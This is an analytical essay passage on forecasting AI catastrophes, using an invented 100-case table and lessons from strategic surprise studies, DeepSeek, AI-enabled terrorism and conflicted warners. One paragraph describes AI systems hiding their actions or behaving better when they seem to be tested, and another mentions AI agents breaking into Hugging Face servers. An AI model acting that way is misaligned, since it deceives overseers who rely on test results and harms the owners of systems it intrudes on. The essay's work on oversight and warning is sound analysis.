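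### One hundred catastrophes

Suppose we could look back on 100 AI catastrophes. Before 90 of them, somebody had warned of that kind of danger. In 45 of those 90, the people in charge had also believed the warning. In 15 of those 45, somebody had also given a specific warning, with a mechanism, an actor and a rough date.

| What counts as a prediction | Predicted | Unpredicted |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody named the kind of danger | 90 | 10 |
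| The people in charge also believed it | 45 | 55 |
| Somebody also gave a specific warning | 15 | 85 |

For the same set of catastrophes, the share that nobody predicted is 10% by the loosest standard for what counts as a prediction and 85% by the strictest. People will choose the standard that suits them. A company being sued would prefer the strict one, because it could say that nobody had foreseen the particular failure, while the plaintiffs would prefer the loose one. Japanese judges faced much the same choice over TEPCO, whose engineers had foreseen a large tsunami but not the earthquake that caused it.

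The standards also suggest different remedies. Thinking up new kinds of danger could help in only 10 of the 100 cases. In another 45, somebody had named the danger, but the people in charge had not heard the warning or had not believed it, so they needed a better channel or a more trusted messenger. In the remaining 45, they believed the warning but did too little. Better evidence about particular systems might have helped in as many as 75 cases (90 − 15), by making a general warning specific enough to use.

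As governments get better at acting on warnings, a larger share of the disasters that still happen will be ones that nobody foresaw. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 catastrophes would have happened without intervention, and that people had named the kind of danger beforehand in 190 of them. If governments prevented 100 of the 190 and none of the other 10, the unforeseen share would rise from 5% (10 of 200) to 10% (10 of 100).

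An AI catastrophe would very probably count as predicted by the loose standard, since people have already described all four kinds in the table. On current evidence, it would probably count as unpredicted by the strict standard. The loose standard seems fairer for judging a government that took no general precautions, because governments can take such precautions without knowing when a catastrophe will happen or who or what will cause it. The strict standard is fairer for judging an official who had to decide about one model on a particular day.

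### Surprise without an enemy

These ideas come from the study of surprise attacks, in which somebody usually planned the surprise. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), defines a strategic technological surprise as a technological development that unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions, changes a strategic domain and requires a major response. Such a surprise can happen without anyone intending it. The paper lists four causes of surprise in the older cases: an enemy's deception, a belief that the event cannot happen, leaders who are busy with something else, and organisations that fail to share information. Only deception requires an enemy, so most of what scholars learned from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war may still apply.

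Langan Riekhof and Lin's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model shocked American policymakers in early 2025 but not most AI researchers, who could follow Chinese progress in published papers. Officials were surprised partly because they seldom talked to those researchers. But Langan Riekhof and Lin also say that China specialists had not considered that engineers might tailor their software to get more out of weaker chips. Experts had therefore foreseen the kind of event but largely missed the mechanism. The case is a good argument for better contact between officials and researchers, though this contact might not have revealed the mechanism.

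The comparison with surprise attacks has other weaknesses. Japan had a plan to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941, and American codebreakers might have found it. Before a loss of control or a military misreading, there may be no plan to find. This makes it more likely that nobody will foresee the particular event, even if many people foresee that kind of event. But researchers do have one advantage over the Israeli analysts who tried to predict what Sadat would do, because they can run the same model thousands of times and see what it does.

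Terrorists who use AI would still have a plan, but fewer people might know about it. Rep. Josh Gottheimer said that September 11 took years of planning, training camps and dozens of people, and that AI is "collapsing all of that" (Office of Rep. Gottheimer, *At Intelligence Committee Hearing to Review 9/11 Commission Findings*, 2026). If each member of a plot has a 5% chance of giving it away, the authorities would learn of a 30-person plot 79% of the time (1 − 0.95^30) but of a three-person plot only 14% of the time. Smaller groups would produce fewer of the tips and informants that stopped most of the plots in Dahl's study, which also makes it more likely that nobody will foresee the attack.

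An AI system may also hide what it is doing, or behave better when it appears to be in a test. People could then fail to foresee the danger because they never saw the evidence. They might also disbelieve a good warning because they had reassuring test results that contradicted it. A long record of passed tests could leave them as certain of the wrong answer as Whaley's victims of deception, even if the system does not intend to deceive anyone.

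An AI catastrophe may leave much less time to respond than the older cases did. Stalin had six months of warnings, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face got into its servers within about three days. Australia's prime minister learned of the Medicare breach 92 days after it happened. A warning that takes that long to arrive cannot help with a three-day event, however specific it is. Short notice makes it more likely that the people in charge won't hear in time, or that they will hear and believe the warning but have no adequate response ready. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend writing and rehearsing response plans beforehand, which would help with the second problem but not the first.

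Most of the general warnings about AI are public, whereas in 1941 very few people were allowed to read Magic. A minister can hardly claim not to have heard that AI might be dangerous, so a failure to pass on strategic warning is less likely than it was before Pearl Harbor. Disbelief is more likely, because the minister has also heard experts say the opposite and has seen many alarming forecasts fail to come true. Much of the evidence about particular incidents, however, is still inside the companies, as Buchanan said, and they can fail to pass it on just as the CIA did.

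The people who receive warnings about AI may also benefit from it, whereas Admiral Kimmel had nothing to gain from Japanese aircraft carriers. AI companies sell the systems they are warned about, and governments want the economic growth and military advantage. The Straits Times reports that President Trump and some key allies oppose drastic limits on AI development. The House Intelligence Committee warns of terrorists using AI and, in the same recommendation, urges intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, with rigorous testing and human oversight. An agency could have sound reasons to do both, but these mixed motives make it more likely that people will believe a warning and still fail to act adequately.

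After a disaster, inquiries tend to ask why the warning failed, which lets policymakers deflect blame for their own inaction. Langan Riekhof and Lin want reviews to also ask why leaders did not heed the warnings or prepare contingency plans, and what the consequences were. They also want a devil's advocate who challenges policymakers rather than analysts. Israel's experience gives some reason to doubt that a devil's advocate would help. The reviews seem more promising, because a leader who expects to answer for inaction has a reason to act before the disaster. But they would work poorly for a catastrophe that left nobody able to hold a review.

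Some of the people who give the warnings also profit, which makes listeners more likely to disbelieve them. Lawson argues that a company's disaster exercises can serve as marketing aimed at Congress. A listener who suspects this can give more weight to people who lose something by speaking. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes his warning harder to dismiss as advertising, though it doesn't make him a better forecaster. Evan Hubinger, who did not resign, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. It is unclear whether that remark served his employer's interests, since it could impress investors but also alarm regulators.
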